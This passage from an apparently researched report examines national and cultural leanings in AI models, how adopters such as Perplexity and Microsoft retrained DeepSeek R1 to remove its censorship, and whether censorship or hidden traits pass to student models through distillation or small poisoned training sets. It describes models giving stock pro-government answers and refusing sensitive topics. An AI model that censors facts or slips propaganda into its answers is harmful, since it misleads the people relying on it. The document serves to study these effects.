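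American influence does not easily explain the results for the other three models. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and France's Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries, including France. With only six countries in the comparison, a model that was closest to the United States might have been closer still to a country that was left out, such as Canada or Sweden.

The best comparison of Chinese and American models is *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, by Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025). They gave ten models from each country a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. They looked at which items each person or model rated higher than others, so that a general tendency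 to give high ratings would not affect the results.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The models and the American respondents both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more permissive about homosexuality than the American ones.

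Five of the models refused some of the World Values Survey questions, so the 0.30 figure leaves them out. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people, but the lean towards Americans was much stronger in every model.

There is less evidence about models from the Gulf. Nguyen and Ahmad tested AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers, but could not place it on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, tested 26 models, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Qatar's Fanar and Jais-2 from the United Arab Emirates. They asked each model survey questions with no country mentioned, then asked it to answer as someone from each of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When no country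 was mentioned, most models gave answers unlike those they gave for any of the 16 countries. The researchers take this as a sign of a Western default, but an outlook can be unlike Egypt's or Iran's without being Western. The finding also may not apply to the three Gulf models, since it describes most of the 26 models rather than all of them.

### Studies that found national differences

Some researchers have found that models do reflect the cultures of their home countries. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, collected 281 statements from a debating website and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. The American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, for example, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. Across six traits, the differences between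 the American and Chinese models followed the differences between American and Chinese people.

However, for this comparison the researchers counted only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. If the groups had agreed on 250 statements and disagreed on 31, the 250 would not have affected the result. The study can therefore show what the models disagree about, but it provides little evidence of how much they disagree overall.

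Two other studies suggest that the differences are real but moderate. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested five models and found that Alibaba's Qwen and the multilingual model BLOOM were less aligned with rich Western democracies than the others, and 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights principles, especially on gender. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that DeepSeek judged behaviour in dilemmas about institutions more harshly than four American models did, by an average of 0.48 points in Mandarin and 0.23 in English. In Mandarin dilemmas about personal relationships, DeepSeek was more lenient than the American models. A general Chinese outlook would not easily explain that reversal, and the researchers suspect that DeepSeek's training in Mandarin included moderation of particular subjects.

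### How far to trust the surveys

A model's answer to a survey question can change for trivial reasons, while a person's usually reflects something fairly stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Röttger and colleagues (2024) found small changes in wording could alter models' answers by more than the differences between the preferences being measured.

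Khan and colleagues then tested five leading models on 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference. Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they offered four options, each favouring one country in the pair. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

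Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of this noise there was in their own test. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation when repeated + variation when reworded) ÷ variation between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models. This was true of 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question, or 42%. Rewording the instructions changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 cases, though usually not by much. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study.

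Luther and Brown's results also differed between two studies that used the same survey with slightly different set-ups. DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 97 in one study and 69 in the other, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 52 to 76. V3.1 was therefore the closer of the two models to the United States in the first study, but V3 was closer in the second.

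Claims that a model is "closest to Finland" therefore deserve little trust. The general lean is more reliable, because all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the same side of the map, and the friendly and combative tones moved them further towards that side on average.

### Advice in the model's own words

More people ask a chatbot for advice about their marriage than ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and presented them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as coming from people in ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (the advice put the family or group first) to 5 (the advice put the individual first).

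On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The gap was largest on questions about marriage and women's careers. On workplace questions, the models were slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys, and tended to advise caution about challenging a manager. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of Japan.

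The size of these gaps is doubtful because the advice and the surveys covered different topics. Jeripity Venkata, for example, compared advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. The gap for Germany was 0.68 points, nearly as large as for India, which suggests that advice may simply score as more individualist than survey answers do. Still, the models often encouraged people to put their own wishes first, so the individualist lean appears in advice as well as in answers to multiple-choice questions.

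All three of those models are American, so the finding that Chinese models share the lean still depends mainly on numerical ratings. Buyl and colleagues found regional differences when they had models describe political figures in their own words, so a test of Chinese models' advice on family life might find some too.

### The language of the question

Some models reflect a culture better when asked questions in its language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown found that asking questions in Chinese instead of English reduced six models' total distance from China by 15%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came close to China's survey results when asked in Chinese. DeepSeek's two models stayed closer to the United States in both languages, even when told to answer as Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues likewise found that asking in Chinese only slightly reduced the lean towards Americans.

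Models' answers matched Middle Eastern surveys less closely when the questions were in local languages. Zahraei and colleagues scored how well answers matched each country's surveys from 0 to 1, and switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by an average of 0.05. This may be because the models are less capable in these languages. The models also treated Arab countries as more alike in Arabic than in English. When asked to answer for each of 14 Arabic-speaking countries, they gave the same answer for all 14 on about two thirds of the questions in Arabic, compared with under half in English.

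The models in Jeripity Venkata's test responded differently to a change of language. When users named their country, writing in its language instead of English made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. It had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's advice.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison of language and model, using 11 models from nine developers in five countries. Each model wrote about 14 subjects, such as immigration and religion, in 16 languages, including Swahili. For each subject in each language, it wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers then used software to estimate where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. A neutral passage about immigration might be closer to the model's arguments for immigration in one language and closer to its arguments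 against it in another.

Language mattered much more than the choice of model, but most of the variation in these neutral positions came from neither. Differences between passages on the same subject, by the same model and in the same language, made up 88% of it, mostly because the requests were worded differently. The other 12% was systematic. Of that part, 62% was related to language and 12% to the choice of model, or about 7% and 1.4% of all variation.

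The effect of each language depended on the subject, so none consistently favoured one side. But the effect was similar across models. The average shift of the other ten models partly predicted how one model's position would shift between languages, with a correlation of 0.61. This may be because models from different companies learned from the same text in each language. The researchers' translations could also be responsible, since every model received the same ones. Swapping similar words within a language had a smaller effect than changing the language, but that doesn't rule out the translations as a cause.

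How an AI tutor in a Kenyan school presents immigration could therefore depend more on whether pupils use English or Swahili than on whether the model is American or Chinese. It could depend even more on the exact wording of a pupil's question.

### Why models from rival countries lean the same way

Shared training text is a likelier cause of the common lean than American ownership, which can't be the whole explanation because Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English, so a Chinese developer that wants as much text as possible will use a great deal of English. It may filter that text for statements about Taiwan but not for attitudes to divorce.

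Many developers also train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls "care". The American respondents rated care higher than any other moral value, while the Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. A Chinese company that trains its model this way could make it answer more like an American without intending to. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may also play a part. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models, although this would not explain the lean in OpenAI's own models. Haslett and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

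Nguyen and Ahmad are sceptical that training text explains the lean. AceGPT's developers trained it on Arabic text, but its position was not near any Arab country when the researchers filled in its missing answer with a neutral one. The Qwen models learned from a lot of Chinese text but were still on the self-expression side. Nguyen and Ahmad think the test, with its ten questions in English, may be partly responsible. Their doubts are reasonable, but AceGPT is a weak counterexample because it received its Arabic text in post-training and may have kept leanings from pretraining. Haslett and colleagues also found the lean when they asked in Chinese, so English questions can't fully explain it.

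These models also have American chips in common. None of the studies included a model known to have been trained on Chinese chips, so the surveys alone can't rule out an effect of hardware. But there are better reasons to doubt such an effect. Nobody has explained how a chip could make a model more tolerant of divorce, whereas Waight and colleagues changed a model's political answers just by changing its training text. The lean also appears both in Gemini, which Google trains on its own chips, and in models trained on other companies' chips. A more direct test would be to give the same surveys to Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which was trained on Chinese chips. If it showed the same lean, American hardware could not be the cause.

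Having few chip makers is a separate problem from having few developers. If Nvidia supplied every developer in the world, but each trained its model on different text and chose its own examples of good answers, the models could have very different outlooks. If everyone used one company's model, they would all get the same outlook, even if that company ran it on five brands of chip.

More developers would not necessarily bring more variety. Haslett and colleagues tested models from about ten companies and found the same lean in all of them. Another company that trained its models on the same web pages with the same methods would probably add little variety. A shortage of chips matters here mainly if it stops someone from pretraining a model on a substantially different collection of text.

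### Effects on people who use the models

A shared cultural leaning would matter more if it changed how people write or think. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks related to their cultures, with and without suggestions from an AI model. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more Western, both in what they wrote about and in how they expressed themselves. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

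This was a controlled experiment, so it is good evidence that suggestions can change what people write, but not that the Indian participants came to hold more Western values. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase to save time may not agree with it, or may not notice that it differs from what they would have written.

AI suggestions may change opinions too. Tao and colleagues cite an experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which a writing assistant influenced the opinions people expressed and, at least for a short time, what they believed. But its designers gave the assistant a particular opinion to promote. An ordinary chatbot's cultural lean is usually less obvious, so it might persuade people less in a single conversation but might be harder to notice and resist over several years of schooling. Neither experiment tried to measure such long-term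 effects.

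## Can the people who adopt a model change its values?

Adopters can change a good deal about a foreign model, but how much depends on their access to it and whether they can find the leanings they want to remove. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. By the end of February, an American company had published an altered version that would discuss it.

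### What each form of access allows

| Access | What the adopter can change | What the adopter needs | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | The text that the model receives before and during a conversation | A careful writer and some testing, but no chips | Replace the model, overrule the instructions or close the account |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | The weights of a private copy, which stays on the developer's machines | Typically hundreds or thousands of example answers, but no chips | Reject the examples, retire the model or close the account |
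| Full weights | Everything, in principle | Chips and engineers, plus text or examples for any retraining | Stop publishing new versions, but not recall old ones |

Using instructions alone, Kenya's education ministry could give an AI tutor the relevant pages of the national syllabus and tell it to answer questions about contraception from them. But developers usually train their models to put the company's rules above a customer's instructions, so the tutor might still decline some questions. Instructions may also only partly work. Qwen, for example, kept much of its preference for China after researchers told it to be neutral.

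Some developers of closed models will fine-tune a copy for a customer. A ministry that used this service would upload sample questions with the answers it wanted, and the developer would train the model and rent it to the ministry. The ministry would never hold the weights, and if the developer retired the underlying model, the ministry would have to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer one.

An adopter that downloads a model's full weights avoids any filter on the developer's website. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, on 10,030 questions that R1 censored. The downloaded version clearly refused only 13 of them, while the same model on Alibaba's website was much stricter. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that any restrictions in the weights are in every copy. R1 had restrictions of this kind, so downloading it did not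 remove them.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, produced the altered version of R1 and called it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and retrained R1 using 40,000 prompts about them, but did not disclose where the new answers came from. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that Perplexity released the weights under a permissive licence. Other adopters could therefore use the new version without repeating the work.

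In its documentation for *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. The company reports that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original, and calls its answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

Naseh and colleagues checked this with their 10,030 questions, all of which R1 had censored. They had collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, and discarded any that other companies' models treated as unsafe. R1 had given a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of the 10,030 and refused to answer the rest. R1 1776 did neither for any of them.

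R1 1776's answers were not always more accurate than the original R1's, however. The researchers found a way to make the original answer too, then had two OpenAI models compare the two versions' answers to 600 of the questions. One judged the original more accurate 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. AI judges make mistakes, and these figures don't measure how often either model was wrong. But they suggest that Perplexity was more successful at making the model answer than at making its answers accurate.

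A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, had another problem. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested it with an automated search in which each sensitive subject led to related ones. When they rounded the model's weights to save memory, it refused to discuss ten groups of subjects that are sensitive in China. Without the rounding, it refused none of them. Perplexity had tested the unrounded version but was giving customers the rounded one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

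The leaning towards the Chinese government probably returned because Perplexity's retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled some of those changes. If retraining moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, for example, rounding to the nearest tenth would return it to 0.5. The restored leaning would then come from DeepSeek's training, since rounding has no obvious tendency to create one. An adopter could bring it back by accident while trying to save on chips.

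Microsoft made its own version of R1 in April 2025, using about 350,000 examples on blocked subjects. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (2025) that it answered 99.3% of 3,300 test prompts in 11 languages, compared with 99.1% for R1 1776 and about 45% for the original R1. They rated R1 1776's answers less satisfactory than their own model's, probably because many followed a template and were less relevant.

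These adopters added values as well as removing DeepSeek's. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, the original R1 praised the Chinese government's policies. Both American versions listed arguments on each side and used China's one-child policy as an example of coercion. Microsoft also partly replaced DeepSeek's ideas about what a model should refuse with its own, by adding 110,000 training examples about safety and when to refuse. Its model declined to describe how to steal certain cars, while the original R1 and R1 1776 both gave an overview.

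### Learning from DeepSeek without its censorship

An adopter can also use a Chinese model as a teacher to train another model, the student. CTGT, a San Francisco company that customises AI models for businesses, tested whether a student would pick up the censorship of its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In this research, which Albergotti reported in July 2026, the teacher and student gave conflicting answers about the detention of Uyghurs.

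The student model had never been censored in this way, although the headline said the research showed that censorship "can be undone". CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT wanted to make it better at financial calculations, such as pricing options. When the student made a mistake, DeepSeek wrote a short hint at the point where the reasoning went wrong. The student continued from there, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens. For comparison, CTGT trained another copy with hints that GPT-OSS had written itself.

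CTGT then tested the models on 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was about China and the other was about something similar elsewhere. For example, one pair compared the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to a famine, with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. AI models from four American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how fully it reflected the facts, and their scores closely matched a sample of 96 human ones. CTGT subtracted each model's average score from 100 to get an avoidance score, then calculated:

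gap = avoidance on Chinese subjects − avoidance on similar subjects elsewhere

For DeepSeek, this was 71.21 − 25.76 = 45.45. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* gives these gaps for the main models:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained with its own hints | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained with DeepSeek's hints | −1.39 |

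DeepSeek's hints therefore did not make the student more evasive about China. Some readers of cgorlla's post thought this was obvious, because the training data was about finance and contained nothing politically sensitive. The founder replied that even an expected result needs evidence, and that many companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one.

The result could have been different, because a student can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. Penligent describes an experiment in which a model told to prefer a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. This worked reliably only when teacher and student came from the same or a similar base model, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) also found that undesirable behaviour could pass from altered Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5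 models to students trained only on harmless data. CTGT plans a harder test, with a Chinese teacher and a Chinese student.

A model picks up censorship much more easily when its training data includes examples of it. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. It also began to censor some other subjects. An adopter that trained a model on DeepSeek's general conversations could pass on the censorship by accident.

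Two studies disagree about how much DeepSeek's own distilled models censor. The company used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that none of them censored more than 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. But Rager and colleagues found that the largest, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, refused many subjects that are sensitive in China. The two teams used different questions and methods, which may explain the disagreement, but an adopter who read only one of the papers could be misled.

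Developers of closed models try to stop competitors from training other models on the answers these models give. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. So a closed model's developer may restrict what adopters do with the model's answers, as well as how they use the model itself.

### A Singaporean model on a Chinese base

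Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, launched it in 2023 to reduce the English bias of the leading models, according to Computer Weekly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) reports that Alibaba released a rival, SeaLLM, within days of SEA-LION's debut that December.

AI Singapore built some earlier versions on American models. *SEA-LION*, a paper by its developers, presents one based on Meta's Llama and another based on Google's Gemma. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B covered 119 languages and dialects and had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Its developers had also given it extra training in translation and in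 working across languages, according to Tech Edition (2025), which helps in Southeast Asia, where people often mix English with local languages. These reasons for choosing Qwen are unrelated to which chips Singapore owned.

Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore selected regional data and tested the model. They gave it further pretraining on more than 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore's documentation, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, adds that the final stage used about 8 million questions and answers. Using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the extra pretraining took about:

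6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations

A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would need about 13,300 hours for this training, so 128 of them could finish in under five days. The same 128 chips would need more than four years to pretrain Qwen3-32B from scratch on 36 trillion tokens. By starting with Alibaba's model, Singapore avoided more than 99% of the pretraining but accepted Alibaba's choice of text for that part.

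Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* reports that the new SEA-LION ranked first among open models with under 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. A high score suggests that the model understands these languages and something of their cultures, but gives little indication of whether the model has kept Qwen's political leanings.

Nobody seems to have published a test for those leanings in SEA-LION. They are worth testing for because Colville and colleagues found them in other foreign models built on Chinese ones. Qwen 3's answers also varied with the language of the question, so researchers could usefully ask both Qwen3-32B and SEA-LION about China's claims in the South China Sea in English, Vietnamese, Malay and Filipino. If both models give similar answers that favour China, Singapore's extra training probably left that leaning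 in place.

### Leanings that adopters miss

Adopters can only correct a leaning they know about, and a test may miss one if it uses the wrong kind of question. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compared ten American, Chinese and community-made models. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about an activity in China than the same request about another country or an invented one. They were especially likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful events in support of the government. An adopter who tested only whether a model would criticise the Communist Party would miss these refusals.

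R1's censorship also depends on the task and the language. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. When they translated their English questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but 61% in Farsi. An Iranian adopter who found the Farsi answers acceptable might not realise how different the English ones were.

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine its internals as well as question it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searched for internal differences between models and found that both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model contain a pattern associated with support for the Chinese government's positions. It also designed a 30-question test to measure how the pattern affected the answers. Few schools or ministries have anyone who could do this work.

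Small languages create further difficulties. Thirty examples may be enough to change a model's answers about Taiwan, but they can't teach it how Kenyans discuss marriage or religion in Swahili. For that, a ministry would need a large amount of good Swahili text and native speakers to judge the model's answers. If the ministry used a foreign model to translate examples from English, it might bring back the foreign outlook it was trying to avoid.

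Many adopters will not try to change a model at all. When a reader asked CTGT's founder why the company had not started with a Chinese model already altered to refuse less, he replied that such models are "not the default choice for most users or enterprises". This is only his impression, but it is plausible, since most people who open a chatbot want answers and have no interest in training a model. Because people tend to keep the model they are given, the institutions that supply one have considerable influence. If the Kenyan ministry changed its tutor once, most pupils would probably use that version as it is.

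The ministry would also have to keep up with new models. AI Singapore has already moved to a newer Chinese base, Qwen3.6-27B, according to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. AI Singapore can reuse its data, but it can't assume the new base shares the old one's leanings. An adopter that stays with an old model avoids this work but misses out on improvements in ability.

### Chips for running and adapting a model

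An adopter that wants to keep control of a model needs somewhere to run it. The full R1 1776 has 671 billion weights, each taking up two bytes:

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,340 gigabytes

An Nvidia H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 17 of them. Rounding the weights can reduce this number. A commenter on cgorlla's post lists a heavily rounded version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 140 gigabytes, which would just fit on two H100s. The same commenter lists a similar version of Kimi K3 at about 1.5 terabytes, which would need 19.

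Smaller models need less hardware. CTGT's 20-billion-weight finance model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Alibaba says the Qwen-based SEA-LION can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes. At two bytes each, SEA-LION's weights would take up 64 gigabytes, so the laptop version must use rounded weights. After what happened to R1 1776, an adopter would be wise to test that version separately.

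Retraining a model takes more memory than running it, because the chips have to keep track of changes to the weights. Naseh and colleagues trained their small Qwen model on four Nvidia A100s, but they considered retraining a model the size of R1 beyond the means of academic researchers. A university could rent enough chips for a few days to retrain such a model, then run it on fewer.

An adopter without chips can pay another company to run an open-weight model, but that company may change or withdraw it. Perplexity's customers received the rounded version of R1 1776 without being told that it behaved differently. Microsoft's version of R1 lasted less than eight months on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers with companies that run models. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no provider has offered it there since 12 December 2025. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could still run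 it.

An adopter can't keep a copy of a closed model. When Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 19 days in June 2026, spare chips would not have let them keep using those models. If the Kenyan ministry ran an open-weight tutor on its own machines, neither the developer nor a foreign government could remotely change the tutor's answers about contraception, unless someone had secretly built a way to do so into the hardware or software. But the ministry would need replacement chips when the old ones wore out.

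## Is it wrong for suppliers of computing power to shape what AI systems value?

A ministry that runs its own AI tutor still depends on whoever sells it replacement chips. Philosophers disagree about whether this dependence is wrong in itself, or only if the supplier uses it to change the tutor's answers. They also disagree about whether any values are right for everyone, which affects whether a supplier could be justified in insisting on them.

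### Whether bias needs a neutral standard

Calling a model biased seems to assume that it could have been neutral. Bladon and Bent could measure how far post-training moved Qwen towards China without assuming this or deciding what the right answers were. But anyone who objects to the change needs some idea of how the model ought to answer.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. For example, if the tutor declines to discuss contraception, pupils will rely on whatever their parents, friends or church have told them.

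The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains, he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because schools and other institutions inevitably help some ways of life more than others. A ministry might not intend to favour secular families over Catholic ones, but any lesson on contraception will suit some families better than others.

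Fisher and colleagues still think that developers should try to get closer to neutrality, and describe eight ways of doing so, all of which have drawbacks. A model that refuses every political question treats all sides alike, but it might also fail to tell members of a minority what their legal rights are. Another approach is to make sure that people can choose among models with different leanings. The market as a whole could then be more balanced than any one model, though not if a shortage of chips or training on the same text left everyone with similar models.

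Someone can reasonably complain about a model's bias without believing that a perfectly neutral model is possible. The complaint might be that the answers are false, that they treat a group unfairly, or that the wrong people chose them. Complaints about chip suppliers are mostly of the last kind.

### Universal, local and negotiated values

Universalists believe that some norms, such as basic human rights, are right everywhere. If every girl has a right to accurate medical information, a tutor wrongs her by hiding it, even if most Kenyans approve. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just.

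Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend a version of this view. They want developers to train models to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow for local values only where these don't conflict with those requirements. For example, a model would have to give accurate failure rates for condoms, but it could follow a society's own view on whether unmarried couples should use them.

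Governments can make this difficult by ordering developers to have their models mislead people. Kazeev and Phan would let a developer obey an order to leave something out if it interpreted the order as narrowly as possible and disclosed it. An order to state a falsehood is worse. If the law doesn't allow the model to stay silent instead, the developer has to obey or leave the country.

Even if the same moral norms are right for everyone, as universalists hold, it doesn't follow that a chip supplier may enforce them. Your neighbour may be right about how you should bring up your children, but that doesn't entitle him to cut off your electricity until you agree.

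According to relativists, each society's norms apply only in that society. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* reports that authoritarian governments use a similar argument against Western values in AI. But relativism protects Kenya from American interference less than it seems to, because "Do not impose your values on other societies" is itself a norm for everyone. If American norms favour spreading American values, a consistent relativist can't say that Americans are wrong to do it. Relativists also have to decide who speaks for a society whose members disagree, and in practice that is often whoever governs.

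Pluralists look for fair terms among people who will go on disagreeing. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had found the true morality could not persuade everyone else of it, so building it into powerful AI could lead to domination. He also rejects what he calls a "naive" cultural relativism, on which whoever controls a territory may decide how people use AI there. He discusses three ways of choosing principles instead:

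- **Look for existing agreement.** People with African, Islamic, Western and Confucian beliefs support human rights for different reasons. But they agree more about protection from violence than about rights to services such as health care, so this may not settle what a tutor should teach.
- **Ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were.** Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. Someone who could turn out to be either an American official or a Kenyan pupil would have little reason to let the official decide alone.
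- **Add up people's opinions.** The result depends on whom you count. Kenyans are less than 1% of the world's population, so a worldwide vote would give them almost no say over their own children's tutor.

Kazeev and Phan describe a related proposal by Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in which a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of Kenyans approved of teaching teenagers about contraception, the tutor would support it 60% of the time. Its answers would together represent the country's views quite accurately, but a pupil who asked once would hear only one view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that people should be able to see a genuine conflict of values, which favours a tutor that explains both sides.

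Later work puts more weight on how people reach a decision. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, human ratings and written constitutions all fail to give a developer the legitimacy to settle questions on which people reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed a theory based on fair processes in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). Its central idea, as presented in a talk at the University of Oxford, is that developers must be able to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want the people affected to negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, so a tutor and a legal assistant might follow different ones.

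Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values can negotiate a bad agreement. That is a good reason to make some rights non-negotiable, but it doesn't justify letting the country that sells the chips decide everything else.

### The argument for using chips as leverage

American officials rarely give a detailed moral argument for spreading their country's AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, who praised an agreement for "ensuring aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow". He did not explain in that passage what the partners should be aligned with.

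A fuller argument might go like this. Every model has some values, so somebody will influence them. A democracy should do it, because voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but not a dictator or a company's chief executive. A few democracies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they should use that power to give AI systems everywhere decent values.

The first step is true, but it doesn't follow that one government has to choose for everyone, because different countries can use models with different values. Some leanings also aren't chosen by anyone, since models seem to have picked up some of China's official views from web pages that the models' developers never meant as political training.

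The more serious problem with the step about democracy is that the supplier's voters are not the people who will use the tutor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. Bob's power over Andrea isn't arbitrary, because he has to answer to her. If he answered only to the voters of another town, he would be accountable, but not to Andrea. Likewise, an American government that decides what Kenyans' tutors may say answers to American voters, not to Kenyans.

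Even American voters would struggle to hold their government to account for this, because it is so secretive about export licences and model testing. American policy can also change every four years, so what tutors teach Kenyan students about sex would depend on who won the last American election. One president might want the tutors to recommend contraception and the next might prefer abstinence.

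A defender could reply that if the United States holds back, China will fill the gap, and Chinese citizens can't vote out the people who write the rules for Chinese models. This is a good reason for American companies to offer an alternative, and perhaps for Kenya to choose it, but it doesn't justify taking the choice away from Kenya. Controlling access to chips is also an imprecise way to improve an AI tutor's answers.

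The argument works better for a few narrow limits. Kenyan sex education mostly affects Kenyans, but a model that helps someone make a nerve agent endangers people in every country, so no single country's voters can claim the right to allow it.

### Power that nobody uses

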